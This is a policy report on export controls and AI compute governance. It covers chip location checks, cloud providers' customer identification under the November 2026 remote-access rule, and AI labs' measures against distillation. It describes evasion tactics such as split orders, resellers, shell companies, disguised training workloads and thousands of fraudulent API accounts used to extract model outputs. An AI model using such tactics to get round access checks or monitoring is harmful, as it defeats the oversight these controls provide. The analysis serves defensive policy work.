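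A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby only if the key exists nowhere else. If someone extracts the key and copies it to a cheap computer near the landmark, that computer can answer while the chip runs in another country. The chip therefore has to keep the key where neither its owner nor altered software can read it. The number the landmark sends also has to be unpredictable, because otherwise a smuggler could have the chip sign answers in advance and store them on a computer near the landmark. Relaying the question to a distant chip doesn't help the smuggler, because the relay can't make the signal travel faster.

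But the signal could travel by radio, which covers about 300 km per ms through air, 1.5 times as fast as signals in ordinary fibre. A cautious checker would assume that speed, so a 10 ms reply would prove only that the chip is within 1,500 km. In the Singapore example, this would still rule out Hainan.

The landmark also provides no information about a chip that doesn't reply. A chip may be offline because a smuggler disconnected it, but also because a hospital has strict privacy rules or a data centre has a broken cable. A seller could require periodic replies in the sales contract, visit the buyer if the replies stop, and refuse further sales if the buyer gives no good explanation.

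### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Reuters reported that the location feature would estimate distance partly from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and that it would be available first on the company's Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a cloud company can use it to show a regulator that its chips are in place, but a smuggler can leave it out.

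The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting six months after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its authorised location or that someone had tampered with it.

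Nvidia has argued against building government-mandated controls into chips. Its main concern is the "kill switch", a function that would let someone disable a chip remotely. Hackers or hostile states could discover one and shut down hospitals or power companies that depend on the chips. Supporters of location checks reply that measuring a chip's response time does not require the ability to disable it. They seem right about the basic method, which uses a signature that recent chips can already produce. But any software that responds to requests over the internet gives attackers something new to probe, and a six-month legal deadline would leave little time to test it.

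Chip makers also fear that foreign customers will buy from competitors instead, and China has given them some reason to. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to add tracking to exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

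China's regulator, like an American inspector, has to take a company's word about something it can't easily see. Nvidia could partly answer the concern by publishing the location software's source code and letting customers record every message the software sends, but this would not prove that the rest of the chip has no hidden functions. Honest buyers outside China might still accept a location check in return for faster licences, especially in the five countries where they now need licences.

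### How ready other hardware checks are

Policy writers have proposed many other ways to govern AI through hardware, often without saying whether engineers can build them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 of them into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The rest are speculative. The table gives the ratings of five that monitor how people use computing power.

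| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own machines |
| Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it on disguised work |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | A customer can spread its work over several providers |
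| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other supercomputing can look similar |
| Counters on the chip that record its operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype that resists tampering |

The ratings are lowest in the situations where checks are most needed. Billing records work well when the provider is honest, but two rival governments checking a treaty would want counters that neither could falsify. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations. Ansari considers these counts weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults and software on the machine can access them.

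One proposed alternative would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would let the chip work only while it had an unused allowance of computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But stopping a chip when its allowance runs out is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes, so this design would face much stronger objections than a location check.

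Ansari recommends making governance hardware tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, just as a broken seal reveals tampering at a nuclear plant. He doesn't think the hardware has to be impossible to break into. Tamper evidence would suit location checks, since a smuggler who cut open a chip to extract its key would also have to keep the chip away from inspectors. The approach would work only if inspectors visited often enough.

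Time may be the bigger constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, when he was writing, it would be finished between late 2031 and 2034. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, but he expects that concentration to weaken over a similar period.

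## How cloud providers identify the customers who rent their chips

A chip that never leaves a data centre in Singapore will pass every location check, even if an engineer in Beijing uses it over the internet. Until November 2026, this remote use was usually legal. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100 could rent one, and US export rules included no general requirement for cloud providers to identify their customers.

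### Why renting was not exporting

US export controls apply when somebody sends goods, software or technical know-how abroad. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether selling computing time over the internet counted. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and that the provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. The main exception was that an American provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or develop missiles in certain countries. BIS extended its reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), because a foreigner who runs a program on an American server sends in data and gets results back but never receives the program.

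The 2009 opinion fit the services of its time. The company that requested it described customers sharing a changing pool of machines, where nobody could tell which computer a given user was on. In a large AI rental, the provider typically reserves a block of chips for one customer for weeks or months and knows which chips they are.

The gap began to matter after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. iFlytek, which is on the Entity List, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The headquarters test of November 2023 stopped Chinese companies from buying chips for their foreign operations without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* gives the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in another country. But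 a Chinese developer could still rent from a non-Chinese provider, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned chip exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train AI models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advised data-centre operators to consider this statement when taking on clients or adding capacity. In January 2026, BIS began to license some chip sales to China on the condition that the company receiving the chips uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely (Federal Register,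 2026).

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that US cloud providers identify their largest AI customers and report the risky ones, instead of refusing every customer from China. They saw less need for a blanket ban on renting chips than on exporting them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. In a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), they recommended restricting named organisations, such as those on the Entity List, and extending the restrictions to a whole country only if a serious danger appeared.

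Under the scheme, the full checks would apply only to customers whose computing use meets or exceeds a threshold. Egan and Heim first suggested the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and later supported 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than a frontier developer or about as much.

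The provider then has to notice which customers are approaching the threshold. This is often easy, since a rental of that size costs tens of millions of dollars and the customer usually negotiates it with a sales team. If a customer buys computing in small amounts, the provider adds up the chip-hours and sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access.

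The company that wants 4,000 chips for ninety days would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25, roughly what outsiders estimate it took to train GPT-4, the company would trigger the 50 per cent warning after about 72 days but never the other warning. If the threshold were 10^26, the provider would not have to check the company at all.

For a customer above the threshold, the provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It also records the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It checks all of this against government registers. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for and names anyone it will sublet to.

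Next, the provider compares the customer with the government's "high-risk" profile and reports any match. Directors who currently work with research institutions in a country of concern, or capital from an unclear source, would be fairly strong warning signs. An internet address in such a country is a much weaker sign, because honest staff travel and a dishonest customer can easily route its traffic through another country. Egan and Heim also list large data flows to or from a country of concern, and requests for far more computing than today's leading models need.

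After the rental begins, the provider looks for changes, such as a contract that grows beyond the stated project, or signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model. It keeps records of the customers it refused as well as those it served. The records of refusals could help an investigator later, because a front company that one provider refuses will probably try another.

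A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could order a provider to suspend a customer, and Egan and Heim suggest that it carry out spot checks, reward whistleblowers and impose substantial fines for deliberate violations. The weakest step is the statement of purpose, because the provider can rarely confirm it. The scheme excludes small models by design, although Egan and Heim acknowledge that some already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

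### The proposed rule of January 2024

The US government tried to impose some of these duties through two executive orders. In January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, to fight hacking. In October 2023, President Biden told the department to make providers also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their own customers.

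The US Department of Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes it as essentially a know-your-customer (KYC) programme for foreign customers. Providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The requirement would have applied to rentals of any size, from a student's small web server to a company's thousands of chips. It would not have covered American customers, but providers would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign.

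President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, but there was no longer a legal basis for requiring reports of AI training. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Wise (2026) told cloud companies in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* to expect to verify customers more carefully and document individual transactions. BIS acted in November under the powers it already had.

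### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It controls the chips themselves, by requiring a licence to supply them to a data centre that will rent a large amount of computing to certain customers. BIS did not declare that renting out computing was now an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the position of 2009 and 2014 without entirely overturning it.

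The headquarters test for chip buyers decides which customers count. The table shows who needs the licence.

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| A seller knows that a data centre will provide more than the threshold to such a customer | The seller, before it ships the chips |
| A data centre already has the chips and later starts to provide that much | The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer |
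| A data centre was already providing that much before 19 November 2026 | The data centre, within 90 days |

An operator can need a licence even if it took no part in the original export. It can also need one when the chips are only a small part of a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster explain that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply. BIS will decide applications case by case.

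The rule seems to leave out chips that have never left the United States. A provider that rents chips in Ohio to a company in Shenzhen hasn't exported them, so it can probably still rely on the old opinions. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the House bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the November rule already did so.

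#### Knowledge and ownership

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law covers more than certainty. BIS's 2009 opinion quotes the definition, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An operator could hardly deny knowing where a customer was based if it saw the customer's invoices go to Shenzhen, its engineers log in from there and its contract name a Shenzhen court. But an operator that checks carefully and is still deceived by a front company may well lack the knowledge that the rule requires.

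To keep operators from avoiding the question of who owns or controls their customers, BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence". They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. This is broader than the licence test, because the provider has to find out about a Chinese investor's minority stake even if it doesn't make the investor the customer's parent.

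#### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement applies when the data centre provides more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold. If the 4,000 chips in the running example were H100s, they would total about five times the threshold. If the company had a Chinese parent and the data centre was abroad, the operator would need a licence, even though the same rental would fall well below Egan and Heim's 10^26 operations.

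The two thresholds differ so much because TPP measures the rate of computing and Egan and Heim count the total. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The November rule therefore covers many customers that are nowhere near training a frontier model, including some that only want to run one. But a customer can't get under the threshold by renting for a shorter time. Heim and colleagues had recommended that providers measure the rate as well as the total, because a developer could train a model partly at one provider and then move it to another.

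As chips improve, customers will need fewer of them to exceed the threshold, and ordinary businesses will come closer to it unless BIS raises it.

#### Linked data centres

An operator has to add up the computing it provides at "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a site in Singapore with 400 H100s and a site in Malaysia with another 400 each have a TPP of about 6.3 million, which is under the threshold. If the two sites are linked, their total is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence.

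How to count several Chinese customers at the same site is less clear. Suppose ten unrelated start-ups rent 100 H100s each. No single customer is close to the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million. In its explanation, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest. It also lists the counting method as a subject for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

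#### Recommender systems and existing services

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to decide which shoes to advertise. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the provider needs some way to tell the two uses apart.

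Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier services "contestable". An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule. It might still apply for the licence, because it could lose its supply of chips in a dispute with BIS.

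### What usage data reveal

To tell AI training workloads from advertising workloads, a provider can start with records it already keeps for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues sorted these records by how much they reveal and how easily a customer can falsify them, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Data | What the provider can learn | How a customer could mislead it |
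|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Fairly easily, with false or borrowed details |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job | By changing how the job runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | What kind of job it is | In the same way |
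| Code and data | What the customer is actually doing | Providers don't normally see this |

Workload classification means using such records to sort jobs into types. A large training run in 2024 was recognisable because tens of thousands of chips worked at a nearly constant rate for weeks, exchanged data with one another in regular patterns and sent little to the outside world. By contrast, a chatbot service is busier when more people use it, and it constantly sends answers over the internet.

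Heim and colleagues report that researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT and reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing ten types of model. This is encouraging but doesn't show that a provider could enforce the November rule in the same way. Researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody had a reason to disguise a job, for example by making the training of a language model look like that of a recommender system. Developers have also since made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers during training, so part of the process looks like ordinary use of a model.

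Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining classification with a declaration. The customer states what it will run, the provider's software compares the statement with the usage data, and a person follows up if the two don't match. This works better than classification alone because the software only has to test one specific claim.

#### Privacy

Providers generally promise to look at a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law requires it. Without that promise, many companies would not put their most valuable models on rented computers. Heim and colleagues accept this limit and rely on information about a job that providers can collect without looking at its code or data. Even this information can be sensitive, since detailed records of memory use may reveal something about the customer's data.

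"Confidential computing" could eventually let providers check what a customer ran without seeing the customer's code. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that the provider cannot look into but that can produce a signed statement about what ran inside it. A customer could use this statement to prove that it had run only a recommender system. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use. Until providers can demand the proof, the feature mainly makes it easier for a dishonest customer to hide what it is doing.

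Identity checks also create a privacy risk, because the provider then holds the home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners. European data-protection law limits how companies may use such information and where they may send it, so one government may require a report that another restricts. The provider can reduce the privacy risk by keeping identity files apart from usage records and giving few employees access to both.

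### Resellers and split orders

The easiest way to get around a threshold is to split an order among several providers, as bank customers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers abroad. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold, so none has reason to apply for a licence, and the developer gets 2,100 chips, nearly three times the permitted number.

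Dividing the order slows the training of one large model, because chips in training exchange data constantly and connections between distant data centres are slow. Egan and Heim therefore expect frontier developers to prefer a single large cluster. But dividing the order has almost no drawback if the developer only wants to run copies of a finished model, since each copy can answer questions independently. The developer can then keep its own chips at home free for training. So a threshold is a better defence against foreign training of the largest models than against other uses of rented chips.

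A provider can look for split orders among its own accounts by comparing payment cards, owners, telephone numbers and login times. To find orders split across several providers, it needs its competitors' help, which may raise problems under antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Two providers scramble their customer lists and can then find the entries that appear on both, without learning anything about each other's remaining customers. The method matches only identical entries, so if the lists contain company names, a developer that uses a different shell company each time will escape it. Matching beneficial owners would work better, if the providers have identified them.

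Heim and Egan also proposed that providers tell the government every six months how much computing they had rented to each region, including small orders. A sudden rise in orders just below the threshold would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't identify anyone.

Resellers are harder to deal with because the provider may never meet the real user. If a Singaporean cloud company rents 2,000 H100s and sublets 1,000 of them to a developer in Hangzhou, the data centre's owner sees one customer with genuine Singaporean papers. The November rule covers indirect access, so the owner needs a licence if it knows about the developer, but it will find out only if it asks.

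The chip owner can require a reseller by contract to identify every large customer, impose the same duty on any further resellers, and keep records for inspection. The owner can also check the reseller's customer list against its own metering of chip use. In a 30-day month, 2,000 chips provide up to 1.44 million chip-hours. If the chips were busy throughout and the listed customers account for only 900,000, the owner should ask who used the rest. A reseller could invent customers to fill the gap, so the owner should contact a few customers on the list directly, as arms exporters do with the end user named on a certificate.

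### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if front companies are rare. In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 customers, 20 of them fronts for companies barred from renting its chips. Its check flags 90 per cent of the fronts and 2 per cent of the honest customers, which comes to 18 fronts and about 200 honest customers.

| | Number of customers | Flagged | Not flagged |
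|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Honest customers | 9,980 | about 200 | about 9,780 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 218 | about 9,782 |

Of the 218 flagged customers, only 18 are fronts, so about 8 per cent of flags are correct. The check is still useful, since a flagged customer is about forty times as likely to be a front as a customer picked at random. But a provider that closed every flagged account would lose about eleven honest customers for each front it removed, so it should instead ask flagged customers for more evidence, such as bank records or a call with the owners. If each follow-up takes four hours, the 218 cases will keep one employee busy for about five months.

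The provider can improve these odds by checking fewer but riskier customers. Suppose 10 of the 20 fronts are among the 100 customers with the largest orders. The same check on those 100 would flag nine fronts and about two honest customers, so more than 80 per cent of the flagged customers would be fronts. This is probably the best argument for a threshold, although the provider would miss the ten fronts with smaller orders.

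A second check on the flagged customers also helps, but only if it uses different evidence. If a false entry in a company register gets a customer through the first check, it will also get them through a second check against the same register. Asking who paid the deposit is more likely to expose a front company.

### Cost, foreign reach and lost customers

Critics of KYC point to its cost to banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of very large customers and providers, most of which already have compliance departments, and that the customers have already given much of the information to their banks.

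This reply is less convincing for the November rule. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, which many companies that aren't trying to build a frontier model can afford. A provider must also check customers that turn out to have no Chinese parent, since it can't know this beforehand. Microsoft can handle the extra work, but a small data-centre company in Thailand may have to hire a law firm for each large contract. A shared service that verified customers for many providers would reduce the expense, but a front company that fooled the service would then be accepted by all of them.

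Foreign operators have a stronger complaint about the rule's reach. The US government is telling a Malaysian company which customers it may serve in Malaysia, with chips the company may have bought years ago. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the controls on chip sales, and restricting sales by where the buyer is headquartered does make little sense if the same companies can rent the chips in another country. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. The threat may secure cooperation as long as everybody wants American chips, but it gives those countries a reason to look for other suppliers. Heim and colleagues think a lasting system needs international agreement that takes account of other governments' concerns. Banking has had such an agreement since 1989, when the leading industrial countries founded the FATF.

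The last objection is that customers will go elsewhere. In 2023 Egan and Heim opposed a ban on all Chinese customers partly because they feared it would take business from American companies, encourage China to build its own chips and deprive the United States of information about what Chinese developers were doing. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that restrictions on remote access would probably also limit innovation in the United States. Supporters can answer that the November rule does not cover small rentals or recommender systems and lets BIS license the rest.

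The quality of that answer depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it refuses nearly all of them, the rule will amount to the ban that Egan and Heim opposed, at least for large rentals abroad. Chinese developers would then have to use domestic chips, rent in the United States while that remains legal, or rent through a front. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short to know which they would choose.

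## How AI labs check who uses their models

A developer that can't rent enough chips can get by with less computing if it trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It can buy those answers from the lab that made the stronger model, unless the lab recognises it and refuses. The company that wants 4,000 chips may therefore also be a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, perhaps under another name.

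Labs sell much of the access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. A lab may want to refuse rivals, companies that its own rules or the law exclude, and people who would use a model to break into computers or make weapons. The lab has time to notice a rival, which usually needs a great many answers, but it has to check for dangerous users before granting access because they may need only a few.

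The wording of a request often doesn't help a lab tell who is asking. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a security firm that looks for flaws in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them. An unknown customer in North Korea could ask a model the same questions as the firm.

### Payment signals and identity documents

The lightest checks use data the lab already has, such as payment details, internet addresses and when an account is active. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company uses such data to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which pass on requests from people it would not serve directly.

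A lab has to work out which accounts belong together, because counting each account's requests isn't enough. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges (a request and its answer) over ten days in June to the Chinese developer Zhipu, which was using 273 accounts. That is about 1,100 exchanges per account per day. In another ten-day period, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily send.

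If the signals look suspicious, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban the accounts of users who don't provide it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images.

OpenAI has similar requirements, and its *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. Getting 1,000 verified accounts would therefore require 1,000 people with genuine documents, which is expensive but not impossible. Those people could be nominees, like the owners named on a shell company's papers.

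### Verified organisations

A business that verifies itself with Anthropic gives its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative shows photo identification. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, the intended use and proof that the representative has authority to act for the business. It may check the answers against official registers and screen the business for risk.

Neither company's published list of questions mentions owners, although OpenAI's screening may cover them. A newly formed company in Singapore with a Chinese parent could answer every listed question truthfully without revealing that parent.

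### Vetted access to cyber models

The strictest checks apply to models that are good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's programme for these models, Daybreak Access, covers authorised defensive work. According to The Stack, it has two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Members of Daybreak Red can also use models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, to look for vulnerabilities and test whether an attacker could exploit them.

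OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID and the state of their device, and runs know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, applicants have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. The passkey makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. It does little to stop an approved member from misusing the model, so the lab still has to monitor members' activity. When a company applies, an administrator must approve and submit the application, so at least somebody at the company is answerable for it.

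Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public. It reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil them, though it may have missed some.

Vetting would be useful in biology for the same reason, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about the same virus. BlueDot Impact suggests asking biology customers for their intended use and for evidence that they use risky capabilities responsibly. A lab could, for example, ask for the name of the biosafety officer at the customer's institute, then contact that officer through the institute's switchboard.

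### Anthropic's ownership rule

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its existing ban on customers in China to cover any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership subjects it to control from a region where Anthropic doesn't sell. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

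To apply this to a subsidiary, the lab has to trace the chain of shareholders. The announcement doesn't specify whether the lab should multiply the holdings along the chain or treat every majority holding as control, but its broader wording about control suggests the second method.

That wording also matters for a joint venture in which a Chinese company owns exactly half. The US Treasury's rule would count that stake, but Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%" would not. The threshold also doesn't cover a company in Singapore owned by Chinese individuals, because it refers to corporate owners.

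Resellers are harder to check because the lab has to know who their customers are as well as who owns them. Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese developer, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to its parent. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect users' exchanges as training data. This is plausible, but a company that only wanted to profit from demand for American models might offer the same selection. Like a chip owner, a lab can require resellers to identify their large customers and to require the same of any resellers they supply, but only if it knows that an account belongs to a reseller.

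OpenAI and Google have a different policy, and both confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were legal, although all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. OpenAI said it served Chinese-owned customers in places where it could monitor compliance and detect distillation (InternetUA, 2026, *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google*). In June, OpenAI had cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government.

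OpenAI's approach gives customers with legal access less reason to hide behind a proxy, but it also lets a rival collect answers until OpenAI catches it. Anthropic admitted to the Financial Times that its own ban was hard to enforce.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) published evidence from Anthropic's customer logs and accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A June letter to two US senators also accused Alibaba, according to yam News' *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The September report named seven developers.

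| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | about 24,000 for all three |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | included above |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | included above |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | about 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
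| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not given |
| September | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

The seven also included MiniMax, for its proxy service, and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's exchanges from data vendors. No check on customers would have exposed SenseTime's purchases, because buying transcripts doesn't require an account.

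The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Anthropic says some exchanges came from Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sending some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as if they came from their own models, though the two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training too.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times's request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. In September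 China's Commerce Ministry said similar accusations by the US government had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as partly about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts is fraud whatever one thinks of distillation, but it is harder to determine who was behind them.

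### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic said in February that it had linked each campaign to a developer through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which is good evidence that one operator ran them but doesn't identify the operator. To identify operators, Anthropic used the metadata, which it traced to specific DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, matched to the public profiles of senior staff.

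An engineer at DeepSeek might use Claude privately to write code, so linking an account to an employee is weak evidence of a company campaign. The evidence is much stronger when hundreds of coordinated accounts send thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill. MiniMax's traffic also matched the company's public product plans, and the company redirected nearly half of that traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

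Proxy services make it harder to identify who is using a model. Anthropic found that some accounts in a group that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account's membership in the group therefore doesn't show which company sent a given request, and the totals for each developer depend on how well Anthropic separated the traffic.

Showing that the answers ended up in a finished model is even harder, because a lab's logs normally don't record what happens after an answer leaves its servers. Anthropic could sometimes see more. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which is fairly direct evidence if the account belonged to SenseTime. Tests on the finished model can provide separate evidence.

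Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine its logs. It also used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which would slow those companies. But it had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because it was telling its customers that rivals had got past its defences more than 150 million times. The accusations are probably right about the main companies, but the exact counts are less certain.

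Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions but did not publish an error rate. An independent auditor could measure that rate by giving Anthropic's investigators a mix of accounts, including some from companies that had agreed to take part, and counting how often they named the wrong company.

### Sharing evidence

One lab may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic says Zhipu used another American lab's model to solve cybersecurity problems and Claude mainly to grade the answers, so neither lab's logs would have shown the whole project. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. yam News reports that Anthropic also works with OpenAI and Google on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

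A second lab's conclusion is most useful if the lab reached it independently. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of addresses labelled "Alibaba" and OpenAI finds the same addresses in its logs, this confirms that the same operator used both services, but only Anthropic has identified that operator as Alibaba. It would be better for each lab to write down whom it suspects before they compare names.

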